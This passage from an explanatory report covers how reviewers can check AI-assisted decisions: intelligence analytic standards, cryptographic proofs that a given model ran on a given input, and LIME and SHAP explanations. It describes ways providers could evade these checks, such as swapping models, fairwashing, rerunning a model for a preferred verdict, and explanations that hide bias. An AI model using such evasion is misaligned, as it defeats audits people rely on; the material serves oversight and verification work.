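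The first standard concerns the quality of sources, data and methods. Analysts should describe how accurate, complete and recent the information is, and whether someone may have falsified it. The draft cites no sources, so its claim about the buyer might come from an official register or from an informant with a grudge. Hughes and colleagues warn that a model's output can combine sources of varying reliability.

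The second standard concerns uncertainty. Directive 203 gives analysts two sets of terms and ties both to the same ranges of probability:

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
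| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

"Very likely" is therefore a numerical claim, and the reviewer can ask where the number came from. Suppose developers tested the classifier on 1,000 past shipments, half of them weapons-related. It flagged 450 of the 500 weapons shipments and 25 of the 500 innocent ones, so just under 95 percent of its flags were right. But suppose only 1 in 100 of the shipments it now screens is weapons-related. Among 10,000 shipments, it would flag 90 of the 100 weapons shipments and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Only about 15 percent of its flags would be right, so in Directive 203's terms a flagged shipment would be "very unlikely" to be weapons-related. A model's score of 0.9 needs similar care, because it means a 90 percent chance only if the score is calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 90 percent of the time when it gives that score.

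Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is about the event, while confidence is about the basis for the judgment, including how much good information the analyst has. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A classifier's score does not measure confidence in this sense, because the same score of 0.9 could come from a complete cargo record or from one with half the fields blank.

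### Information, assumptions and alternatives

The third standard requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. The draft's second sentence fails this test because it states as fact that the buyer is a "front company". The file shows only that the buyer shares an address with a company that once supplied the missile programme, so the label rests on the assumption that a shared address means shared control.

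According to McMahon, to meet this standard a generative AI tool would need to cite original documents so that an analyst could recreate its findings, mark which words come directly from those documents, and be able to report facts without characterising them. In his example, a surveillance team sees a suspected spy drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" has replaced the observations with an interpretation. The tool should instead list what the team saw, then cite a source for the view that such driving may indicate counter-surveillance. It must also keep its assumptions consistent and revise them when new facts arrive, for instance if a later report shows that someone else was driving.

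The fourth standard requires an analysis of alternatives. Under McMahon's test, the tool must offer plausible rival explanations, hold them to the same rules as the main judgment, and explain why each is weaker. For the shipment, rival explanations might be that the buyer makes gas cylinders and that the address belongs to an agent who registers hundreds of companies. A language model can produce such a list on request, but a reviewer still has to check that the rival explanations are serious.

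McMahon chose these two standards because they can be tested simply, and he recommended an experiment. His report sets out criteria but gives no test results, so it supports only his cautious conclusion that AI tools "may well be able" to meet the standards.

The sixth standard, which requires clear and logical argument, is probably the easiest for a language model to appear to meet. The model could expand its draft into an orderly argument, with the shared address as evidence and the gas cylinders as a rejected alternative. But the classifier made the flag, and it may have responded to something else, such as the port of departure. As with the benefits agency's letter, the argument can be correct without giving the real reason for the flag, and Directive 203 governs only the argument.

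McMahon goes further. He wants AI tools to follow principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of which is that an explanation must correctly reflect the process that generated the output. He offers no method for checking whether an explanation is faithful in this sense.

### Who owns the analysis

McMahon proposed adding a passage to Directive 203 requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He was worried by studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own. He also proposed a standing group to monitor how AI affects the standards, and a "pre-mortem" in which one committee imagines how agencies will use the tools and another works out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

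The proposed wording makes someone answerable for the shipment report, and a reviewer could question that person but would not learn from the wording why the classifier flagged the cargo. McMahon also limited it to assessments and judgments, leaving out the large volumes of data that other models may have processed beforehand. This limit is practical because analysts often cannot know where such models were used. But a model that sorts cargo records determines which shipments analysts see, and they cannot use independent judgment to recover the ones it leaves out.

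### From standards to scores

Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) had earlier proposed applying the same standards to AI tools in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*. They adapted a form that the Department of Homeland Security used to evaluate human analysts. Their scorecard rates an AI system from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each of the nine standards and links low ratings to the stages of development where engineers could improve the system.

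In one sample rating, a system that sorts documents by topic and summarises them gets a "good" on the third standard because it states how many reports a summary came from, links to them, and includes documentation of its data, model and purpose. It does poorly on the fourth because it offers no alternative topics or summaries, even though the material was noisy and incomplete.

The scorecard gave developers and analysts a shared list of things to look for, but its three use cases were hypothetical. Most of the features that earn points in the sample are documentation and presentation. A link helps the analyst compare a summary with a report, but it does not prove that the system used the report as its summary implies. A rating for a whole system also cannot show whether a particular flag was right.

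### Citing AI and keeping track of it

Directive 206 sets sourcing requirements for finished analysis. In December 2024, ODNI added ICS 206-01, a standard under the directive for citing public information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence. According to Federal News Network, it covers AI-generated reporting and includes instructions for citing both classification models and generative AI. It also has detailed instructions for describing a source's credibility, and calls for limits on agencies' sharing of unevaluated open-source data. The standard is unclassified and replaced a 2017 document that was not public, so companies and universities can now train people to use it.

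If the hypothetical agency bought its cargo records from a commercial supplier, the reviewer should be able to tell from a citation under these rules that a model was involved. The citation identifies a source but does not preserve the model or show that the model was right.

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), goes further. Signed on 17 January 2025, it contains several duties that would help someone reviewing the shipment:

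- agencies must be able to audit their AI, must do so periodically, and must let their own staff verify the results;
- ODNI's chief AI officer designates a central registry, and agencies must record each of their models in it;
- agencies must keep inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable";
- staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge or reject its findings;
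- people who receive data that AI produced or substantially influenced must be told so, unless security or the protection of sources prevents it.

Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified on the same terms as everyone else. Agencies can also waive minimum risk-management practices if they report the waiver, normally within three days. The directive sets no period for keeping the record of an individual run, so an agency could register its classifier properly and still be unable to show a reviewer what the classifier received on the day it flagged the shipment.

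### Which rules are in force

Directive 203 dates from 2015. An amendment in 2022 strengthened the independence of the ODNI ombuds, and another requires annual training in the standards. The government web page *IC Analytic Standards* dates the latest approval to June 2023. The published text does not include McMahon's passage. Directive 206 also dates from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*.

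Directive 505's status is less certain. It takes its risk rules and impact assessments from National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024, and from a companion framework. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name Directive 505, so the directive's own rules on audits, the registry and accountability may well survive, although they have lost part of their basis. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list that ODNI no longer updates, still includes 505 but notes that intelligence policies are under review.

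NSPM-11 ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, and standard methods for testing and validating AI within 120. Those deadlines fell in September and October 2026. The testing methods may be classified, in which case an outsider could not tell which tests a "validated" model had passed.

The new memorandum calls for rigorous testing and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable, but its main purpose is faster adoption. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has also argued for speed, saying that the agency cannot wait for a "risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

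### What British decision-makers wanted to know

Hughes and colleagues at CETaS, a security research centre in the Alan Turing Institute, studied the people who receive machine-learning outputs. They did the study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the government, and GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency. Between June 2023 and January 2024, they reviewed the literature, held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, and ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented election-security crisis using made-up outputs from a plausible classifier.

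The officials examined AI-based intelligence much more closely than they normally examined other sources. Only a minority asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained and evaluated the models, but all the officials were uncomfortable with models nobody could interpret and wanted corroboration they could understand. They trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes. They thought a model's output could justify an investigation but not, by itself, high-stakes action.

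On that view, the classifier's flag would be a good reason to look into the buyer but a poor one to board the ship. The evidence is modest, since 16 people were reacting to fictional outputs and knew that researchers were watching, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. They also expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became more familiar, though familiarity would not make any particular model more reliable.

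Most participants thought that a final report usually needs to state only that AI played a part, and that the analyst should account for error rates and other technical limits in the overall statement of uncertainty. Hughes and colleagues call this "dimensionality reduction", because the number of technical measures shrinks at each stage until the minister sees only one. This suits a busy reader, who might give a tool extra weight if the report described it in too much detail. But a later reviewer needs the figures behind that single measure, and can examine them only if someone kept them.

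The study's recommendations partly address this. Hughes and colleagues recommended that reports stay readable for non-specialists, with details of a system's performance and limits available on request. They also recommended that the body that sets British analytical standards write guidance on AI-related uncertainty and on when to disclose that analysts used AI. Their other recommendations were training for analysts and decision-makers, optional expert briefings before major decisions, and a formal accreditation programme for AI systems.

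British standards require analysis to be comprehensive, and Hughes and colleagues argue that agencies could fall short of that standard if they ignore AI tools that find patterns people would miss. But checking every output by hand could use up the time the tools save.

### Secrecy on top of opacity

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes the wider problem in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. Secrecy already prevents the public, and often legislators and judges, from seeing what national security agencies do. When an agency uses an opaque model, its own officials may not understand how the model reached a result, so they may be unable to explain it to overseers even when they are willing to. In the shipment case, a congressional investigator with full clearance could read the whole file and still not find out why the classifier flagged the shipment.

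An agency could reply, with some justification, that analysts cannot fully account for their hunches either, and that oversight has coped with this for decades. But unlike a classifier, an analyst can answer a reviewer's questions about new facts and be held responsible for the answers. A classifier may also repeat the same error across thousands of shipments.

Another reply is that neither secrecy nor opacity is a complete barrier. Inspectors and legislators with clearance can see secret programmes, and Directive 505 requires audits, although the agency that uses the model carries them out. Cryptographic proofs might let an overseer confirm some facts about a secret programme without seeing all of it. Hughes and colleagues mention researchers who believe that any software can be made interpretable enough. If they are right, agencies partly choose opacity when they buy or build a system.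 Deeks's argument is strongest where an agency has chosen an opaque system and also audits itself.

### Accepting, qualifying or rejecting the judgment

A reviewer of the shipment file needs more than the model's two sentences. The table lists what to ask for and how the answers should affect the judgment that the cargo is very likely weapons-related.

| What the reviewer needs | Supports accepting | Calls for qualifying | Supports rejecting |
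|---|---|---|---|
| The model version, its input and its output | The agency can reproduce the flag | Part of the input is missing | Nothing links the flag to a known model or input |
| The original sources | They contain the stated facts, and the analyst has described their reliability | An important source is old or untested | They do not contain the stated facts |
| Error rates | They come from similar cargo, with a realistic share of weapons shipments | They come from other goods or routes | They show that most flags are wrong, and no other evidence fills the gap |
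| The assumption about the address | Company records show common control | Nobody has checked it | The address belongs to a registration agent, and the case depends on it |
| Alternatives | The evidence counts against gas cylinders | Both uses remain plausible | The evidence favours gas cylinders |
| Evidence that the model did not use | It points to the missile programme | There is none yet | It points to a civilian buyer |

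Some rows of the table matter more than others. If the agency has lost the record of the run, the reviewer should disregard the flag, but strong evidence from elsewhere could still support the judgment. Rejecting the judgment does not show that the cargo is legitimate. The table tests the conclusion and the evidence for it, so every row could support acceptance even if no one knows whether the classifier followed its intended procedure.

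Suppose the ship docks in two days and the file is incomplete. An informant, whose report did not draw on anything the classifier used, has told the agency that the buyer hired engineers from the missile programme. Analysts estimate that such a report would be 5.5 times as likely if the machine were for missiles as if it were not. The error rates gave odds of 90 to 495, or 1 to 5.5, that the machine was for missiles, so the report makes the odds even. The reviewer could then replace the model's draft with a judgment that states likelihood and confidence separately, as Directive 203 requires: "There is a roughly even chance that the machine is for the missile programme. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one informant and a screening tool whose reasons we cannot check."

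## Proving which model ran and on what input

The Houston teachers could not check their scores because SAS kept its methods secret, and an intelligence agency would guard a classifier even more closely. Cryptography can let an outsider confirm that a particular model produced a particular result from a particular input, without revealing the model or the input. To get the full benefit, the agency has to prepare before it makes the decision.

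### An announced rule, the same for everyone

Kroll and colleagues call the aim *procedural regularity*: an authority makes decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. The idea draws on due process, which requires rules to be general and not written for one person. They divide it into four conditions:

- the authority used the same rule for every decision;
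- it fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect;
- the rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision;
- nobody with an interest in the outcome controlled any random choices.

An authority can meet these conditions without publishing the rule. If a tax office published the signs of evasion it looks for, it would help evaders avoid them. The office can instead announce that it has settled on a rule, and later prove that it used that rule.

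### From commitment to appeal

The main tool is a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency runs a calculation on a file to produce a short string, the commitment, and an opening key. The string reveals nothing about the file, and the agency cannot later find a different file that fits it. One common method adds a long random number to the file, as the opening key, and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse. Without the random number, anyone could discover the contents of a short file, such as a nationality coded as 0 or 1, by hashing each possibility and comparing the result with the commitment.

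For the benefits agency, the protocol would run as follows:

1. Before the first claim arrives, the agency commits to its network, including the threshold of 10, and publishes the commitment in an official journal that establishes the date.
2. For each claim, it records the income gap, savings and nationality that go into the network, and commits to that record.
3. It runs the network, commits to the result and publishes both new commitments with a *zero-knowledge proof*. The proof shows that the committed network, run on the committed record, gives the committed result, and reveals nothing else. The claimant receives the decision itself.
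4. If the claimant appeals, a court can order the agency to hand over the network, the record and the opening keys, and can check that they fit what the agency published.

Committing to a rule early stops the agency from tailoring it to a person. Kroll and colleagues imagine a corrupt tax authority that picks its targets, guesses what their returns will contain and writes an audit rule to match. Because every decision refers to the same commitment, anyone can see that the agency used one rule throughout. An agency that retrains its model, as DWP decided to do, would have to publish a new commitment. The public would then know when the rule changed, but not how.

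With commitments alone, an agency could commit to gibberish or destroy the opening key. A court could then presume that the missing material was unfavorable to the agency, as American federal judges may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence, but it still would not have the network. The proof in step 3 rules out gibberish at the time of the decision, but it does not stop anyone from deleting the files afterwards.

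The agency could extend the proof to a counterfactual. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. A similar proof about nationality would succeed for the flagged claim even with the faulty network, because the network flags that claim with or without the change. Guaranteeing that nationality makes no difference to any possible claim requires a different kind of proof, which covers the network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs.

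Language models complicate this because the software often picks each token at random. An official who disliked a verdict could run the model again until it gave a preferred one. Kroll and colleagues address the same problem in the US diversity visa lottery. They propose computing every random choice from one recorded number, the *seed*. The seed combines a secret the authority committed to in advance, numbers from the applicant and a trusted third party, and an identifier that is hard to change. A reviewer who has the seed can replay the draw.

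### Turning a network into equations

A zero-knowledge proof covers a set of equations, so the agency must first write the network's run as equations. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe the usual method, in which the equations use whole numbers modulo a prime, so only the remainder after division by the prime counts. Modulo 101, for example, 100 + 3 is 2, and −4 is 97.

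Suppose the claimant with an income gap of 7 and savings of 5 is foreign. The run of the sound network becomes:

| Equation | Value |
|---|---|
| *u* = *g* + *s* + 3*n* | 15 |
| A = max(0, *u*) | 15 |
| *v* = 3*n* | 3 |
| B = max(0, *v*) | 3 |
| *d* = A − B | 12 |
| flag = 1 if *d* exceeds 10, otherwise 0 | 1 |

Additions and multiplications translate directly, but the prover uses lookup tables for the max function and the threshold. The table for max(0, *x*) contains pairs such as (15, 15), (3, 3) and (97, 0), where 97 stands for −4. The proof shows that every pair the run used appears in the table. To represent a total of 9.5 as a whole number, the agency would count in hundreds of euros, making it 95, and choose a larger prime. Provers for real networks likewise round the weights to whole numbers on a fixed scale.

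The *witness* consists of the weights, the facts about the claim and all the intermediate values. The agency proves that it knows a witness that satisfies every equation and matches its commitments.

Running a language model with 7 billion weights on 2,048 tokens takes about 10 trillion multiplications and additions, far too many for a reviewer to check one by one. Most of them belong to long sums, and a method called *sumcheck* can verify a sum of about a million terms (2²⁰) in 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier picks a random number and the prover replies with a short polynomial. A prover who starts from a false total has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the error almost certainly survives to the last round, where the verifier can catch it by checking a single value.

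If the prover knew the verifier's random numbers in advance, it could forge its replies. A saved transcript therefore proves nothing to a court that did not choose the numbers. Proofs meant for later readers avoid this problem by computing the numbers from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, instead of picking them at random.

### What a proof costs

Producing a proof usually takes much longer than running the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) ran the public code of zkLLM, a proof system for language models, on the open model Llama-2-7B. The proof took 388.3 seconds to produce. They list a checking time of 2.36 seconds and a proof size of 183 kB, the latter figure from zkLLM's developers. The table compares these results with those for Anchuri and colleagues' own faster method and two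 other systems that Xia and colleagues cover.

| Source | System | Model and hardware | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchuri and colleagues | zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, RTX 3090 graphics card | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Sampled paths | Llama-2-7B, RTX 3090 | 5.8 ms to commit | about 3.4 MB | 12.44 ms |
| Xia and colleagues | DeepProve | Gemma 3 (270 million weights) writing 512 tokens, A100 graphics card | 1,319 s | 18.14 MB | 3.9 s |
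| Xia and colleagues | Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion weights), H100 graphics card | 0.019 s per token | 4.4–7.9 MiB | not given |

The rows cannot be used to rank the systems, because the models, settings and levels of security differ. zkLLM proves one pass through the model, but a written answer needs a pass for every token. DeepProve proves a whole answer at once. Attestable, a company, reports 53 tokens per second, faster than most people read, for a model more than a hundred times larger than the one DeepProve handled.

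Several published proof sizes and proving times are estimates. Anchuri and colleagues arrived at about 1.7 MB for the network's internal values and doubled it to allow for the weights, which gave the 3.4 MB proof size. Xia and colleagues timed zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-weight model and multiplied by 32 layers to get about 25.5 minutes. That is roughly four times the 388.3 seconds above, but on a different card. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves a network layer by layer and links the proofs with hashes. He measured complete layers on an ordinary processor only up to a width of 128 units, where each took 94.2 seconds. His figures for GPT-2, about 68 seconds a layer or 14 minutes for all 12, are projections for graphics processors at a width of 768 units.

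A proof that takes minutes to produce would be too slow for a chatbot, but the delay hardly matters in an appeal that lasts months. Xia and colleagues suggest that providers commit to each computation as they run it and produce proofs only on demand or for random samples. The benefits agency could commit to every record, produce proofs for the flags that claimants contest, and do the same for a random sample of the rest to deter cheating.

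A reviewer also needs someone to check exactly what the software proves. Xia and colleagues report that in the refactored zkLLM code they worked with, a proof still passed when only the weight values had changed, because the code did not tie those values to the claim. They attribute this to a limitation of that code. In a real dispute, this flaw would defeat the purpose of the proof, which is to show which model ran.

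### Checking a few random paths

The method that commits in 5.8 milliseconds is fast because it leaves most of the computation unchecked. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. After running the model, it commits to the *trace*, the list of values computed by every unit. The verifier then sends a random number that selects a path from one output back to the input, through one unit in each layer. The provider opens its commitments to those units' values, their inputs and the connecting weights, and the verifier redoes the calculation at each unit.

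Suppose the benefits agency committed to the sound network but secretly ran the faulty one on the foreign claimant. Its trace contains A = 15 and B = 2. The verifier confirms that the difference is 13, then checks one of the two units at random. The value of A is correct, so the verifier rejects the result only if it checks B, where the committed weight of 3 gives 3 instead of 2. A single path therefore catches the agency half the time. In a layer of 4,096 units, it would find one altered unit only once in 4,096 attempts. Checking more paths raises the chance of detection but makes the proof larger.

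The method needs two extra assumptions to do better than this. The first, which Anchuri and colleagues call *trace separation*, is that when two models give substantially different outputs for the same input, their internal values also differ substantially. The second is that a random path is likely to pass through values that differ. Full cryptographic proofs need neither assumption because they cover every step.

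The evidence for trace separation is experimental. Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts and found measurable differences in every block of layers, small in the early blocks and largest in the last. They also tried to forge traces for the chat version by adjusting its internal values until they matched a chosen output. None of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing. The researchers leave open whether the method can withstand a provider who can invent any output and any trace.

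This method suits an auditor who can send thousands of queries to a provider suspected of substituting a cheaper model. It is less suited to the benefits reviewer, who has only one contested flag to test. The agency's two networks agree on 99 percent of claims, so the assumption about substantially different outputs barely applies to them. The method also reveals the weights and values it opens. Since Anchuri and colleagues have no secure version that works without a live challenge, the agency would have to keep the trace, or be able to recompute it exactly, until a reviewer asked.

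### When the proof covers a different calculation

Most proof systems work on a whole-number copy of the model, while the model that produced the answer used *floating-point* numbers, which hold a limited number of digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

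Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split can vary with the chip, the software and the number of requests running together. This can change the total slightly, so one machine might flag a claim with a total of almost exactly 10 while another does not. In a language model, a tiny difference can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely. The model then continues from a different text, and the two answers diverge.

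Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest provider may be unable to prove the answer it gave, because the whole-number copy of its model produces a different one. His alternative leaves the floating-point model unchanged: the provider records values during the run and later proves that randomly selected steps are correct to within rounding error. On Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, one version of this proof took 450.2 seconds on a graphics processor.

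Song's default settings tolerate errors in steps that make up just under half of the computing work. If half of the work is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss the errors is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even a provider who tried 2⁶⁴ times would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing the checks. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth of the work raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 across the three groups of steps that Song samples, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

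The tolerance is wide because Song is concerned with providers that substitute a cheaper model to save money, which changes most of the computation. But an official who wants a different conclusion may need to change only one word. Altering "unlikely" to "likely" in a model's assessment of whether a shipment was weapons-related would change perhaps one token in several hundred. Song expressly offers no guarantee against small changes made to the output after the provider has done the full computation.

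### Cheaper routes and whom the reviewer must trust

Keeping a signed log takes almost no extra computation. The agency records the model version, input and output, and adds a digital signature that anyone can check. Outsiders then can't alter the entry unnoticed. If the agency also publishes a commitment to the log each day, its own staff can't secretly rewrite old entries either. But the reviewer still has to trust that the entry was true when the agency signed it. Song objects that the signed receipt comes from the same party whose cheating the client wants to detect.

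Re-running the model takes about as much computation as the original run, and the agency has to share the weights and everything else the replay depends on. The reviewer has to trust their own computer, and also whoever kept the files unless an earlier commitment fixes the contents. An exact match is strong evidence that this model ran on this input. A mismatch could come from tampering or from rounding differences on another machine. Engineers can remove this ambiguity by making the software do its arithmetic in the same order everywhere, but they have to set this up before the decision.

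In *refereed delegation*, two parties run the model and a referee settles any disagreement. The referee compares their results at the halfway point to find which half contains the first difference, then repeats the process within that half. For a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons isolate a single step that the referee can redo. The referee has to assume only that at least one party is honest, and doesn't need to know which. This would fit a lawsuit well, with one expert on each side and a court-appointed expert as referee, as long as both sides can see the model and their machines round numbers the same way.

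With *attestation*, the model runs inside a protected area of a chip called a trusted execution environment. The chip measures the loaded software and signs a statement about it with a built-in hardware key. Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof and can keep the weights secret. According to Song, it shifts trust to the chip vendor's master keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets by observing signals such as timing or power use. It also ties the agency to particular chips. A national security reviewer would have to ask whether a foreign government could compel the vendor to misuse its keys.

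Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust in people. The reviewer relies on mathematical assumptions that cryptographers have studied for years, and on the software that encodes and checks the statement. An agency must obtain an attestation when the model runs, but it can wait until a claimant appeals to produce a zero-knowledge proof, provided it committed to its network and records at the time of the decision.

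### Proofs about training

A proof that a network ran does not show where its weights came from. Some systems prove every *update*, meaning each small adjustment of the weights during training. The proof shows that the trainer used the data and method it declared. This is expensive because training repeats the step so many times:

- University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* reports about one minute per update for a network of 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 updates would take a week.
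- Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite about 15 minutes per update for the image network VGG-11, using a system called Kaizen. The same 10,000 updates would take more than three months.
- Xia and colleagues list 122 to 249 seconds per update for VeriLoRA, on language models of 3 to 13 billion weights. It covers a cheaper form of training that adjusts only a small addition to a fixed model, and a proof still takes about a thousand times as long as the update itself.

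Liang and colleagues propose proving a property of the finished model instead. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the difference in error between two groups, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test cases, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer proves the model's score on these cases without revealing the weights. The amount of computation required does not depend on how long training lasted.

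The reported times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion, with test texts of 512 tokens. These times come from benchmarks of separate components and cover only the measured operations, so they are not timings of a complete audit.

A proof of every training update could show that the benefits agency trained its network on the entire declared archive of past cases, but not that caseworkers had decided those cases fairly. A proof about the finished network could expose the stray 2 without giving the auditor the weights, but only if the test cases included foreign claimants just below the limit.

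### Letting the public check a secret process

Kroll and colleagues designed their protocol partly for processes that a government has good reason to hide, such as the selection of travellers for security screening. The public cannot see the rule, but can use commitments and proofs to confirm that one fixed rule produced all the published decisions. A court or other overseer can open the commitments if a dispute arises.

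An independent body could also inspect the rule before use and publish its approval of that commitment. Anyone could then check that the agency used the approved version. Kroll and colleagues give the example of voting machines, where officials have often run updated software instead of the version regulators certified. The check would also catch what Anchuri and colleagues, following earlier researchers, call *fairwashing*, in which a provider runs a biased model on users but shows auditors an unbiased one.

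An intelligence agency could apply this to its cargo classifier by committing to the network, the cargo record and the flag, and giving the proofs to an inspector general or a legislative committee. These overseers could confirm years later that the classifier had produced the flag, even if they lacked clearance to see the cargo record. Publishing the same material would be riskier because the number and timing of the entries could reveal how busy a secret programme was. Publishing one combined commitment at fixed intervals would hide most of this information.

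Omission is harder to prevent, because the proofs cover only the decisions that the agency enters in the log. A benefits claimant who receives a letter can look for the matching commitment and complain if there is none. But the owner of a shipment usually does not know that a classifier flagged it, so nobody outside the agency would notice a missing entry. An overseer would have to compare the log with other records, such as analysts' reports or lists of the ships that officials boarded.

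### A valid proof of a wrong result

Suppose the agency committed to the faulty network before the year began and followed every step of the protocol. The network flags a foreign claimant with a total of 9.5. In the equations, *v* is now 2*n*, so B is 2 and *d* is 10.5. Every equation holds, and the proof is valid. The agency also achieved procedural regularity, since it fixed its rule in advance and added 1 to every foreign claimant's total. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that regularity does not make a rule good policy.

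The proof also does not detect false inputs, such as the income of someone else with the same name. Claimants could find the mistake if they were given the opening key to their own record.

Xia and colleagues describe how a provider could make a small model look like a large one. The provider would keep the large model's structure and number of weights but choose the weights so that the computation reduces to that of a much smaller model. The proof would still pass, because the provider ran exactly the model it had committed to.

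## Simpler models, used as explanations or as replacements

A valid proof can show that the benefits agency ran the network it had committed to, but the claimant and the judge would still not know what rule the network applied. One way to tell them is to describe the network, which people cannot read directly, with something small enough to read, such as a formula with two or three terms. Researchers call such a description a *post-hoc explanation* because it comes after the decision. The other is to make the decision with a readable model instead of the network.

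### A formula that holds near one claim

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates a complex one, around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the complex model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

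Let *f* be the complex model, *x* the case and *h* a candidate surrogate. LIME picks the *h* that minimises

L(*f*, *h*, πₓ) + Ω(*h*),

where L = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *h*(*z*))²  and  πₓ(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

L is the surrogate's total squared error over the altered copies *z*, with each copy weighted by πₓ(*z*). This weight shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the real case grows, and σ controls how quickly. Ω penalises complexity, usually by capping the number of facts the surrogate may use.

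Suppose the agency ran the faulty network, which adds 1 to every foreign claimant's total, on a foreigner with an income gap of 7 and savings of 5. If LIME has access to the total behind the flag, a linear surrogate reproduces the network's behaviour exactly by adding income gap, savings and nationality, each with a weight of 1. The nationality term reveals the fault, but limiting the explanation to two facts would probably hide it. Nationality changes the total by at most 1, and the money amounts usually vary by much more, so the best surrogate with two facts uses the gap and the savings. The claimant would then read an explanation that matches the written procedure.

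Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the case. They also warned that if a model's behaviour is far from linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear surrogate, and suggested telling the user how well the surrogate fits.

### Dividing the result among the facts

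An *attribution* gives each fact a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, takes its attributions from a formula that economists use to divide a team's winnings among the players. For fact *i* out of a set F, the value is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! · [*v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S)].

The sum covers every subset S of the other facts. *v*(S) is the model's average output when the facts in S come from the real case and the rest come from a background set of other cases. The formula therefore averages how much adding fact *i* changes that output, over every possible order of adding the facts one at a time.

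Two facts can be ordered in only two ways, so each bracket has a weight of ½. The example is a national with the same gap of 7 and savings of 5. A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, and each calculation uses a single background claim for simplicity. The table shows the totals for two possible backgrounds.

| Facts taken from the real claim | Background: gap 2, savings 1 | Background: gap 6, savings 1 |
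|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3, no flag | 7, no flag |
| Gap only | 8, no flag | 8, no flag |
| Savings only | 7, no flag | 11, flag |
| Both | 12, flag | 12, flag |

Against the first background, the gap gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½, and the savings also get ½. Against the second, the gap gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, and the savings get all the credit. The claim, the network and the formula are the same in both columns.

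SHAP's formula, correctly applied, can also give different explanations depending on whether it is used to explain the total or the flag. The earlier example of the foreign claimant, the faulty network and the first background shows this if the background claimant is treated as a national. The foreign claimant's total is 13 and the background claimant's is 3. SHAP divides the difference of 10 into 5 for the gap, 4 for the savings and 1 for nationality. If SHAP explains the flag instead, nationality gets zero, because adding it never raises any combination's total past 10.

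Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this additive kind has three properties: the numbers add up to the output, missing facts get zero, and a fact's number never falls when the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before. The attribution is unique only once someone has chosen the output to explain and the background. Exact calculation is impractical for models that use many facts, since 30 facts have more than a billion subsets. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample, often filling in missing facts as if they were independent of the known ones, which can create claims that no real person would make.

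### The smallest change that reverses the flag

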